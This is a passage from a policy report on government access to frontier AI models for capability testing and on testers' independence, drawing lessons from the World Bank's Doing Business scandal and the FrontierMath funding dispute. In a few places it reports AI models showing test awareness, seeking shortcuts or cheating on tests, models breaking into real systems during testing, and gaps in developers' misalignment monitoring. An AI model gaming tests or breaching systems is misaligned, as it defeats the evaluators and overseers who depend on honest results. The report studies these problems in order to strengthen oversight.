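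Reduced safeguards matter because tests count a refusal as a failure, even if the model could have done the task. AISI tested Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The score from such a test indicates what someone who stole the model or was determined to jailbreak it might get out of it. The institute also has to test the released version to find out what an ordinary customer could do.

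Companies usually show customers at most a summary of a model's reasoning. The unedited text can reveal signs of test awareness or attempts to find a shortcut. But the absence of such signs is only weak evidence of good behaviour, as AISI's checks for cheating showed.

A measuring body that held a model's weights could run the model on its own computers. This would solve two of its worst problems, since it could keep secret questions away from the developer and retest exactly the same model in later rounds. Testers could also train the model briefly on a type of task. If its score then jumped, the model probably had an ability that ordinary prompts had failed to draw out. In practice, public bodies hold the weights only of models that anyone can download. Companies have good reason not to send copies of a closed frontier model to several governments, because a stolen copy would be extremely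 valuable. As a reasonable substitute, the company could keep the weights and run the institute's training jobs itself.

Deeper access makes an evaluator a target for attackers, even if it doesn't hold the model weights. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

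Testers can skip levels of access. CAISI can download a Chinese model's weights without speaking to anyone at the company, and METR has read Anthropic's internal documents without having any model weights.

### The American and British agreements

In August 2024 the US institute that became CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*).

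The Trump administration kept the arrangement but changed its terms. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It also added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. According to NIST, evaluators from other parts of government may take part in the tests, and a task force of national security specialists regularly gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which protects secret test questions but reduces what can be published.

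CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations includes tests before and after release. If the count began with the 2024 agreements, that is about two a month, a respectable rate for a small office. But the announcement doesn't give the number of models the companies released over the same period, so readers can't calculate from it what share CAISI tested. It also doesn't show how the evaluations were divided among the companies. For a regular series, the share of models tested would be more informative than the number of evaluations.

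In August 2026 the White House finalised another voluntary framework, this one for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check what the companies had agreed to do or notice if one stopped doing it. An unpublished framework is hard to reconcile with the "verifiable evidence" that the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for in its proposals for strengthening Executive Order 14409.

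Britain's arrangements began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of the leading companies had yet to give AISI pre-release access. Some of the delay may have been practical, since AISI was a few months old and neither side had settled how such a test should work. Access improved later that year, in time for the joint tests with the American institute.

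The White House, not the companies, caused the 17-day interruption in the autumn of 2026. At the pace AISI measured that summer with its smaller token budget, the best models' time horizons grow by only 14% to 19% in 17 days, so the gap did little damage to the long-term series. But British officials lost 17 days of warning about the newest models, and learned that a foreign government could interrupt their access.

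### The European power to demand access

The EU's AI Act sets out how the AI Office can get access to a general-purpose model. Before the Office demands documents, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the company about its own tests and safeguards. The Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents don't establish whether the company is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can request access for the evaluation through an API or by other technical means, including the source code. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

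On paper, this power allows deeper access than anything CAISI or AISI can require. But the Act ties each evaluation to a compliance question or a suspected risk, so it would be hard to justify using the power to collect the same measurement from every company each quarter. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it is doubtful that the power covers models that stay inside a company. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

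By December 2026 the enforcement powers were four months old. The first contested request will probably be a better guide to their strength than the legal text, because a company could challenge the request in court while its model went out of date.

### What missing models do to a series

Missing test results do little harm if the untested models resemble the tested ones, or if they differ in ways that statisticians can correct for using other records. Models that companies withhold meet neither condition, because the reason for withholding them is related to the results they would have received. A company may hold a model back because its abilities are alarming, because the launch is rushed, or because the model is disappointing and a public score would show it.

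A series that tracks the frontier is especially sensitive to missing models, because it depends on the best model in each round. Suppose the best models in three rounds have time horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours, but the developer of the four-hour model doesn't take part in the second round, and the next best model reaches only 2.5 hours. Officials would see the time horizon grow by a quarter and then more than triple, when it actually doubled each time.

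A company that never takes part distorts the trend less than one that takes part only sometimes. If the leading company never took part and its lead stayed the same, the published horizons would be too short but would still double at the right rate, just as tiredness leaves PISA's trend intact if its effect is constant.

Voluntary access also makes a series more complete for downloadable models than for the more capable closed models, because testers can always get a model that anyone can download. This could distort AISI's estimate that downloadable models are four to seven months behind closed ones. If the best closed model were missing from the comparison, the gap would look shorter, and a minister might conclude that downloadable models were catching up.

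The company also chooses which version to provide. AISI received the stronger checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview only after publishing results for the first. The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, up from 3 of 10. That result alone could have been luck, since two equally good versions would produce a rise at least that large more than one time in ten. But the newer checkpoint also succeeded on Cooling Tower, which makes luck a poor explanation. AISI concluded that large jumps in capability can happen without a new release.

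Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone with the earlier checkpoint. Companies keep training a model until shortly before release, so testers who want early results have to accept an unfinished version. But a series might then include an unfinished version of one model and the final version of the next, which makes their scores harder to compare. An institute can correct this by recording the exact version with each score and rerunning part of the test on the released model, for which the public interface may be enough. It cannot make this correction if the company never releases the model.

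The length of the access period has a similar effect. If one company gives testers three weeks and another gives them three days, the second company's model will probably score lower, because testers have had less time to find the tools and prompts that suit it. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15 hours, so three days leave very little room for trial and error. If a measuring body lets access periods vary from round to round, it changes its elicitation, just as it would by changing the token budget.

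### What statistical agencies can demand

Official statisticians solved part of this problem by requiring firms to answer surveys and promising to keep their answers confidential. In Britain, the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 lets the Office for National Statistics (ONS) require businesses to respond, and a firm that refuses can face a criminal fine. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 makes it a crime for ONS staff to disclose information that identifies a person or company, except in circumstances the law allows. Under the UN's principles, agencies should also use individual answers only for statistics. These protections let a firm report a bad month without worrying that a competitor or a tax inspector will see it.

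An institute that measures AI could adopt half of the bargain. Its scores have to name the developer, but much of what it needs to see need not be published, including reasoning traces, training details and plans for future models. The law could require the company to provide this material and the institute to keep it confidential, and forbid its use in prosecutions or procurement decisions. There would need to be an exception for serious danger, which a named official could authorise, because an institute that found an imminent threat could hardly keep it secret.

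### The Labour Force Survey

The ONS's Labour Force Survey, the source of Britain's headline unemployment rate, shows the risk of making participation voluntary. In the early 2010s nearly half of sampled households responded, but by the autumn of 2023 fewer than a fifth did. In October 2023 the ONS suspended the survey's main estimates and published experimental ones built from tax and benefit records. The survey estimates returned in February 2024 with new weights and were labelled as still in development. For about four months, the Bank of England had to set interest rates without one of its standard measures of the economy.

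For an average such as an unemployment rate, the error from non-response is:

bias = (1 − r) × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

Here r is the response rate. Suppose the unemployment rate is 4% among people who answer the survey and 5% among those who don't. If half the sample responds, the published rate is 4% and the true rate is 4.5%. If only 17% respond, the published rate is still 4%, but the true rate is 4.83%. The error grows as the response rate falls, though it would be zero at any response rate if both groups had the same unemployment rate.

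When the pandemic stopped interviewers from visiting homes in 2020, the ONS's survey began to reach too many homeowners and too few renters. The ONS gave renters' answers more weight. It also sampled more households, which kept up the number of interviews while the response rate continued to fall. It ended the extra sampling in the summer of 2023, and a few months later it no longer had enough answers to publish with confidence.

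The parallel with AI has limits. The survey lost thousands of households, mostly through indifference, while an AI series might lose one company out of five because that company decided not to take part. The ONS could adjust its weights because the census and other records described the population. No such records exist for frontier models, and counting Google's models twice would not make up for OpenAI's absence. But an AI tester knows which company refused and can usually test its model on the day of release, whereas the ONS never knew what a silent household would have answered.

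The boost to the sample kept the number of interviews looking healthy for three years, but the response rate was a much better guide to the trouble ahead. CAISI's count of evaluations could mislead in the same way. A measuring body should publish how many models it asked for and how many it received, and decide in advance how many absences would make it suspend the frontier estimate. Otherwise it will have to decide in the middle of a round, while a minister is waiting for the figure.

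### Models that companies keep to themselves

On 15 July 2026, customers could not use Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the dangers from the company's models as of that date, calls it Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes it as an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

A series that measures only publicly released models will miss those that companies are still using internally. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, and time horizons double every four months. The time horizon of its best public model will always be half that of its best internal model. If the company then starts waiting eight months, the series will show a slowdown caused only by the longer delay. A company may also have good reason to wait if it uses its best model to build the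 next one.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) proposes assessing each company periodically instead of each model at its launch. METR had tried this a few months earlier for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, the unedited reasoning traces, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR was studying the risk that AI agents would act against their developers' wishes, but the schedule would suit tracking capability over time just as well, because every company would report on the same date regardless of what it had released.

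Access to internal material can also change what an evaluator concludes. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend, was low. METR's October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the internal version of the company's report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

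The overall verdict was still "low", but the reasons for it had changed. Governments should care about the reasons because good safeguards might keep the risk low for the next model too, while limited abilities keep it low only until a more capable model arrives. The assessment therefore needs to be repeated with every round of capability results.

Jurkovic and colleagues had fairly limited access for this work. They read one report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its next review, published in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private report and extensive other data to assess the risk that AI would take over AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed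 Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "about 2, and possibly more" would have given readers a very different impression.

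Those readers still cannot check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Every public body should insist on being able to disclose at least this much.

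Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks it is too early to rely on outside evaluators to verify companies' claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Her point is weaker for capability tests, which a second institute can repeat if the first publishes its method, but it applies fully to anything an institute learns from internal documents. It would help readers if the institute's reports separated test results from conclusions based on documents they cannot see.

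A less obvious benefit of internal access is that companies find problems while preparing for it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts for outside review by METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

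### Compulsory or voluntary access

The usual argument against compulsion, and a serious one, is that it would make companies less cooperative. Besides a working connection to a model, testers need the company's engineers to explain which software gets the best out of it and to tell them when a new checkpoint is unusually strong. A law can't require this kind of help as easily as it can require documents by a date. A company under orders might route every question through its lawyers and supply exactly what the order named. Industry groups prefer the present system. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that when CAISI announced its May 2026 agreements, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised it for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis".

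The best evidence for this view is that the deepest access so far has been voluntary. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, which is more than CAISI or AISI has been able to insist on. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) ties the decision to a promise the company made in September and to the White House accord it had signed, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The promise and the accord both followed a summer of alarming incidents. Companies may offer the most access when they expect to be forced to give it if they don't volunteer, and less once that pressure fades.

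Voluntary access is also unfair to the companies that cooperate. A developer that lets testers in may have to delay its launch and then see a poor result reported in the press, while a rival that refuses avoids both. Making access compulsory for every developer removes this disadvantage. This is one reason businesses tolerate compulsory statistical surveys, and the ONS can usually phone a firm with a question without consulting a lawyer first.

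National borders are a harder problem for compulsory testing. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer in San Francisco could respond by releasing its models there late, and the law would have little power over a model the developer never sold. The EU's larger market gives it more bargaining power. The United States is home to most of the companies in CAISI's agreements and could reach their internal models, but it has chosen to request access rather than require it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies are due to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under the accord. Auditors may well improve safety, but their results will not form a series unless someone requires them all to run the same tests on the same dates.

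The purpose of compelling access also matters. A company that answers a regulator knows that its answer may become evidence against it, so it will answer carefully and late. If the EU AI Office wanted to measure capability regularly, it would probably get better data from a separate unit that could not pass individual results to enforcement staff, except in cases of serious danger.

A narrow legal duty would get most of the benefit with a modest loss of goodwill. A developer would have to tell the measuring body when any of its models, released or internal, clearly outperformed its previous best. It would then have to provide a named version, with reduced safeguards, for a fixed number of days, and keep withdrawn models available for retesting for a couple of years. Access to weights, staff interviews and most internal documents could remain voluntary, because that is where the developer's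 helpfulness matters most and a leak would do the most harm.

Few governments are likely to pass such a law soon. In the meantime, an institute can publish a table with every round of measurements, listing the models it requested, the versions it received, the days it had with each and the levels of access it was given. A company that refused would appear as a named, blank row. Publishing the table requires no new legal power, although an institute that depends on companies' goodwill may hesitate to do it.

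## Independence from the companies being measured

An institute is independent of a company if it would have published the same result had it neither needed nor feared that company. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to please them even if they ask for nothing. Outsiders can't observe independence directly, but they can examine the ways a company could affect a result and the rules that limit each one.

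### How a company can influence a result

Funding is the most obvious way a testing body can lose its independence from the companies it measures. A tester that relies on contracts from AI companies may avoid questions its customers would dislike, which makes it less useful even if it falsifies nothing. AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, so this problem affects them mainly through the contractors and non-profits whose tests they use. The simplest rule is to take no money from a company whose models the body tests. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the US government use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check its classified tests of AI models. These centres' agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income.

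Free computing from a company is a form of funding. It can also distort comparisons, since a tester with generous credits from one company and few from another may give the companies' models different token budgets. A public body can avoid this by paying for its own computing and giving every model the same token budget. At the median cost AISI reported for Zero Energy, its hardened practice network, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000. An unreleased model has no list price, but the body could record its usage and pay once the company sets a price.

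Staff move between AI companies and the public institutions that test their models. The AI Security Institute advertises that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These people know how companies build and test models, but they may still own shares in a former employer, and a tester who hopes to join a company next year has a reason to test it less strictly. American law bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, and British civil servants must declare relevant shareholdings. The rules on leaving government are looser. American law mostly restricts how former officials may represent a new employer to the government, while British departments can delay a new job or attach conditions to it.

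A company that helps write a test learns what is in it and may steer it towards tasks its own models do well. A measuring body can let companies suggest topics and check that the software works, while still owning the questions and keeping the answers secret.

Letting a company review a draft report can make the report more biased, even though companies do find real mistakes. Suppose a draft contains ten errors that flatter a model and ten that make it look worse. If the company points out only the second ten, the final report will have half as many errors, but all of them will flatter the model. The body should limit companies to factual comments, publish those comments with the changes it made in response, and have someone else look for the flattering errors.

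The threat to withdraw cooperation is the hardest to detect, because a company never has to make it. The body's managers know they will want the next model in a few months, so they may soften a sentence without being asked. A legal duty to provide models would weaken the threat. Without one, the body can at least do what the World Bank did not, and keep the people who negotiate access away from the results, so that nobody who needs a favour from a company can change that company's score.

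### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank lends to governments for development. For 18 years its Doing Business report scored and ranked most of the world's economies on how easy their rules made it to start a firm, get credit or pay taxes. The World Bank (2023) credits its assessments of business conditions with helping to bring about nearly 4,000 reforms. But the countries it ranked were also the Bank's owners, and some of them paid it for advice.

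In 2021 the outside law firm WilmerHale gave the World Bank's board its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021). The investigators reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

China had ranked 78th in the 2017 report, and its officials complained repeatedly that this ignored their reforms. In the draft of the 2018 report, China fell to 85th. Its score had improved, but countries close to it in the ranking had improved more. At the time, the Bank's leaders were asking member countries for more capital, and China was one of the governments they needed to satisfy.

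On 16 October 2017 the team approved the report for printing. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told the team's managers to work out where China would rank if they added Hong Kong's data. It would have ranked 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled out adding the data for political reasons. The team also considered scoring China on the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of their average, but other countries would have gained from the same change.

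A small group then searched for individual data points that could reasonably be questioned. They settled on three, including the credit China received for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, which gave the group an excuse to change the credit, and no other country had a similar law, so the change would not affect any other country's score. The three changes added nearly one point to China's score and returned it to 78th place.

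The investigators also examined changes to three countries' data in the 2020 report.

| Country | Report | What staff changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Data on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes | Rose from 85th to 78th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | An extra point for legal rights and a shorter time to comply with VAT | Overtook Jordan as the most improved country |
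| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | Tax data, to match the Saudi change | No change in rank |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Three reforms left out, and a new scoring method brought forward | Dropped off the list of top improvers |

Saudi Arabia had bought a lot of advice from the World Bank, some of it on subjects measured by the Bank's Doing Business index. In January 2019 Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index, gave a speech in Saudi Arabia predicting that this advice would improve the country's results. By September, Djankov was a director in the department that produced the index, and the draft list of top improvers had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov sent an employee to check Jordan's reforms, and when they turned out to be genuine, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead.

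Most of the employees Machen and colleagues interviewed brought up the sale of advice as a conflict of interest. The World Bank earned money from the advice and wanted its index to show that the advice worked. After the 2018 report, senior leaders arranged advisory projects with China that aimed to improve China's Doing Business results. A country could easily conclude that paying for advice was the way to raise its ranking.

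Azerbaijan's case was different, because Djankov distrusted its government and overruled a team that had confirmed most of its reforms. The late change to the scoring method broke a rule that all the staff knew but could not produce in writing. A measurer with no ties to the party it measures can still treat it unfairly if one manager can change the method just before publication.

Some of this remains in dispute. Georgieva disagreed with the findings, according to the Associated Press' *World Bank cancels business report after investigation* (2021). By then she led the International Monetary Fund. Its board did its own review, concluded that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role, and kept her in the job. Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered illegitimate changes, and did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

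Staff reported the irregularities in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the changes to China's data and only after Djankov had left. Many had feared for their jobs. Some were on short-term contracts, and losing the contract could have meant leaving the United States. The Bank paused the index and published corrections for all four countries that December (World Bank (2020)). On 16 September 2021 it released the WilmerHale report and closed the index for good (World Bank (2021)).

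Chinese officials complained about their country's ranking in the World Bank's Doing Business report, and managers who needed something from those officials had the data changed to improve it. Investigators found no bribe or explicit threat from China. AI testers make at least as many judgement calls as the Doing Business team did. They decide whether a shortcut counts as cheating, whether to repeat a run that crashed, and how long to keep trying different prompts. Anyone who wanted a better result for one model could probably find three defensible changes that would produce it.

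### What the World Bank changed

The Bank launched a successor, Business Ready, in May 2023. Private-sector experts and surveys of firms supply most of its data. Governments may fill in the same questionnaires, but the World Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) explains that the team uses their answers only as a check. If a government and the private experts disagree, the team asks the experts to look again, but the experts can keep their original answers. Bank staff can't change those answers, a rule that would have blocked the kind of last-minute edit that helped China.

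Governments can still meet the team to discuss methods and query the data, but not to change it. The World Bank shares the schedule of these meetings. It also promised to publish all the detailed data, with tools for recalculating every result. It aims to draw less attention to rankings, in which a one-point difference in China's score had changed its position by seven places.

Governments also had a say in the design. The World Bank's *Business Enabling Environment Concept Note* (2022) drew on more than 2,000 comments, about 30% of them from governments, and the Bank published those whose contributors agreed. Listening to the parties being measured is much safer at the design stage, because no scores exist yet and nobody can be sure whom a change will help. An AI measuring body could likewise consult companies on a test's rules before any model takes it.

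The separation between measuring and advising is still incomplete. Business Ready has a regional version that compares cities within a country. The World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025) describes it as "demand-driven" and refers to the "client" that receives the results. Staff on this version can change experts' answers if they have hard evidence and document the change, and the two teams can lend each other staff. The global index is still in the Bank's research department, where Doing Business was. The Bretton Woods Project's *B-Ready for more ill-founded private-sector solutions* (2023) says the Bank ignored civil society groups' demands for an independent evaluation.

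An AI testing body can copy the rule on edits and the list of meetings almost unchanged. For secret test data, cleared reviewers would have to do the checking that the public does for Business Ready.

### FrontierMath

AI testing had a smaller scandal of its own in January 2025, over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch announced the test in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%. It then came out that OpenAI had paid for the test. An Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's connection to it, and one of Epoch's directors apologised, according to Fortune (2025).

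Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions for all but 50, and Epoch could not share them with others without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch had not done so consistently.

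Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to, as Epoch disclosed in reply to the original complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have (The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). If OpenAI's score was honest, the company lost much of the credit for it because of the secrecy.

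Epoch responded by withholding from OpenAI the solutions to the last 50 problems. This check is useful but fairly weak. If a model scores about 25% on the other 250 problems, its score on these 50 has to be roughly 13 percentage points lower before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. About half of the model's score would therefore have to come from prior access before the check could reliably detect it. OpenAI also receives the text of the 50 problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

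Epoch also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. In 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still discloses that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can take this into account when they see GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest tier.

### Current arrangements

AISI's relationship with Google DeepMind is based on a published agreement, which is an improvement on FrontierMath's first contract. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* gives AISI "priority technical access" to the company's models, along with joint research and more exchange of technical information. DSIT (2025) describes it as voluntary and not legally binding, with no financial commitments and no effect on future procurement decisions. The British government had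 signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI earlier that year.

The DeepMind memorandum involves no payments, but it covers work on using AI to protect the country's computer networks as well as testing. Isaac and Larter (2025), giving the company's view in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, describe the research partnership as part of a broader collaboration with the government on "accelerating safe and beneficial AI progress". The World Bank's trouble began when the people who wanted a good relationship with China could also influence China's score. A minister who wants DeepMind's help with other projects has a similar reason to dislike a harsh test result, so testing would be safer in an agreement of its own.

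Joint research creates conflicts of interest for individual staff too. The World Bank barred Doing Business employees from scoring countries on indicators they had advised on, and several of them told investigators that such conflicts were impossible to avoid. AISI could stop researchers from testing a company's models while they are working on a project with that company. This is easy with a large team but hard if only three people know how to run a particular test.

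DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI released in October 2026, came out of a research agreement that Scale signed with the US centre in February 2025. FedScoop reports that the government chose the subject. Scale had experts write the questions and others with doctoral-level training review them. It then tested the models itself. Scale's Max Fenkell thinks the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions, and he hopes to repeat the process in other fields.

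Scale isn't one of the developers in CAISI's agreements, but Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025. A public rule on who may see DualChem's questions is therefore important. CAISI could also run the test on a few models itself and compare its scores with Scale's. With 600 questions, chance alone should rarely move a score by more than about four points, so a larger difference would need an explanation.

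The outside auditors that six companies are due to hire under the White House accord are the least independent of all, because each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Even if every candidate is honest, some will be stricter than others. If five auditors differ at random in strictness and a company picks the most lenient, the verdict will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations more lenient than a typical auditor's.

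Good evidence shows that changing who picks the auditor changes the results. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then polluted less. Measuring a plant's pollution is simpler than measuring a frontier model's capability, but the US government could assign AI auditors in the same way and still have the companies cover the cost.

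In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then banned audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. An AI auditor that also sells safety advice to the same company would have the same conflict of interest that Andersen and the World Bank had.

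### What distance would cost

Companies and testers reasonably reply that good measurement needs help from the people who build the models. Epoch approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before OpenAI agreed to fund it, and OpenAI also supplied technical expertise. Without that money, the test might not have existed or might have been much smaller. AISI would also be weaker if it refused to hire anyone who had worked at a leading company.

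Cooperation with a company can also improve a test after its release. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 faulty FrontierMath problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the original set. Epoch lists a data audit of FrontierMath among its work with OpenAI that year. A company that holds the solutions is well placed to find mistakes in them, although it will probably focus on the problems its own model got wrong.

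Companies help testers unevenly. An engineer will readily explain how to get the best coding score from a model, because customers buy models for coding, but the company has much less reason to mention that testers have underestimated the model's skill with pathogens. Under Executive Order 14409, a model that crosses a classified threshold for hacking ability counts as a "covered frontier model", and the government may then ask to have it for up to 30 days before the company's trusted partners get it. A company in a hurry might prefer its model to score just below that threshold. Testers should therefore welcome advice on every test but do their own elicitation on dangerous skills, and never treat a company's silence as evidence that they have found the model's limit.

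Not all expertise has to come from the companies being measured. SpecterOps, AISI's partner on Zero Energy, does not develop frontier models.

### Which safeguards would have worked

Doing Business and FrontierMath provide a rough test of the usual safeguards, since each either would or would not have prevented the damage.

Making agreements public would have prevented most of the FrontierMath dispute at almost no cost, because mathematicians could have decided whether to take part and readers could have judged the o3 score knowing the terms. It would not have helped in China's case, because China had no agreement with the Bank over its ranking. A public log of contacts would have been more useful there. Chinese officials raised the ranking with senior Bank staff at least four times between 12 September and 14 October 2017, and a log showing those conversations shortly before a rise in rank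 would have invited questions. An AI measuring body could keep such a log from the day a company sees its draft results until publication.

A ban on company vetoes is necessary but not sufficient, since China had influence without a veto. The worst term in OpenAI's contract let it veto the disclosure of its own role. A body may sometimes have to let a company remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, as long as the body can disclose that material was removed, but it should never let a company remove a score.

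Limiting companies to fact-checking is not enough, because the people who raised China's score could have presented all three changes as corrections of fact. The body also needs a rule that any change made after a company has seen the draft must rest on new evidence and apply to every model. The Bank's managers dropped the idea of using China's better-scoring city because the change would have applied to every country, and then looked for one that would not. If OpenAI persuades a tester that its model deserved a second attempt after a crash, every other model should get one too.

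The World Bank's process for reviewing drafts of its own evaluations is more orderly. Its Independent Evaluation Group had been studying Doing Business and sent a draft to management for "factual review and comment" on 8 September 2021, according to the group's report, *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. Management closed the index eight days later. The group still published the report, with lessons for other indexes instead of recommendations for Doing Business, which no longer existed.

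Cooling-off periods address the risk that staff will move to a party they have measured. Nobody had done so in either case, so a cooling-off period would not have helped. Existing rules also often restrict the wrong moves. The World Bank's *Vendor Guide* (2022) requires former staff to wait a year before selling services to the Bank, but this does not stop an analyst from joining the government of a country they have just scored. American audit law is a better model for a measuring body. If an auditor leaves to become a client's chief executive or finance chief, the audit firm generally can't audit that client until a year has passed.

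A year is a long time in AI, so making staff wait that long before joining an AI company could deter good people from working at the institute. A six-month wait on full pay might be a fair compromise. If an institute with 100 technical staff lost ten a year to AI companies, this would cost the equivalent of five annual salaries each year. The institute should also take testers off a company's models as soon as they start discussing a job there, since they may be tempted to favor the company before they leave.

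Mixed funding protects a body only if the body can afford to lose any single funder. The World Bank had well over a hundred member countries and still felt it could not upset one of them during a capital campaign. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations from several sources, but about 95% of the money comes from one philanthropy, Coefficient Giving. That money includes $600,000 for computing in July 2026, and such grants are a good way to avoid relying on companies' credits. Epoch also names its corporate clients, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but doesn't give the amounts, so readers can't tell how much it depends on any of them. It requires full editorial independence over work it publishes, and discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. A public body should publish the amounts and hold no such shares.

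A government institute is more likely to be short of models to test than of money. If AISI could still publish a useful report after any one company stopped cooperating, no company would have much power over what the report contained. Downloadable models help, as does a policy of testing every important closed model through its public interface on the day of release if the company has refused earlier access. The company would then know that refusing could not keep its model out of the report.

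## Independence from the government of the day

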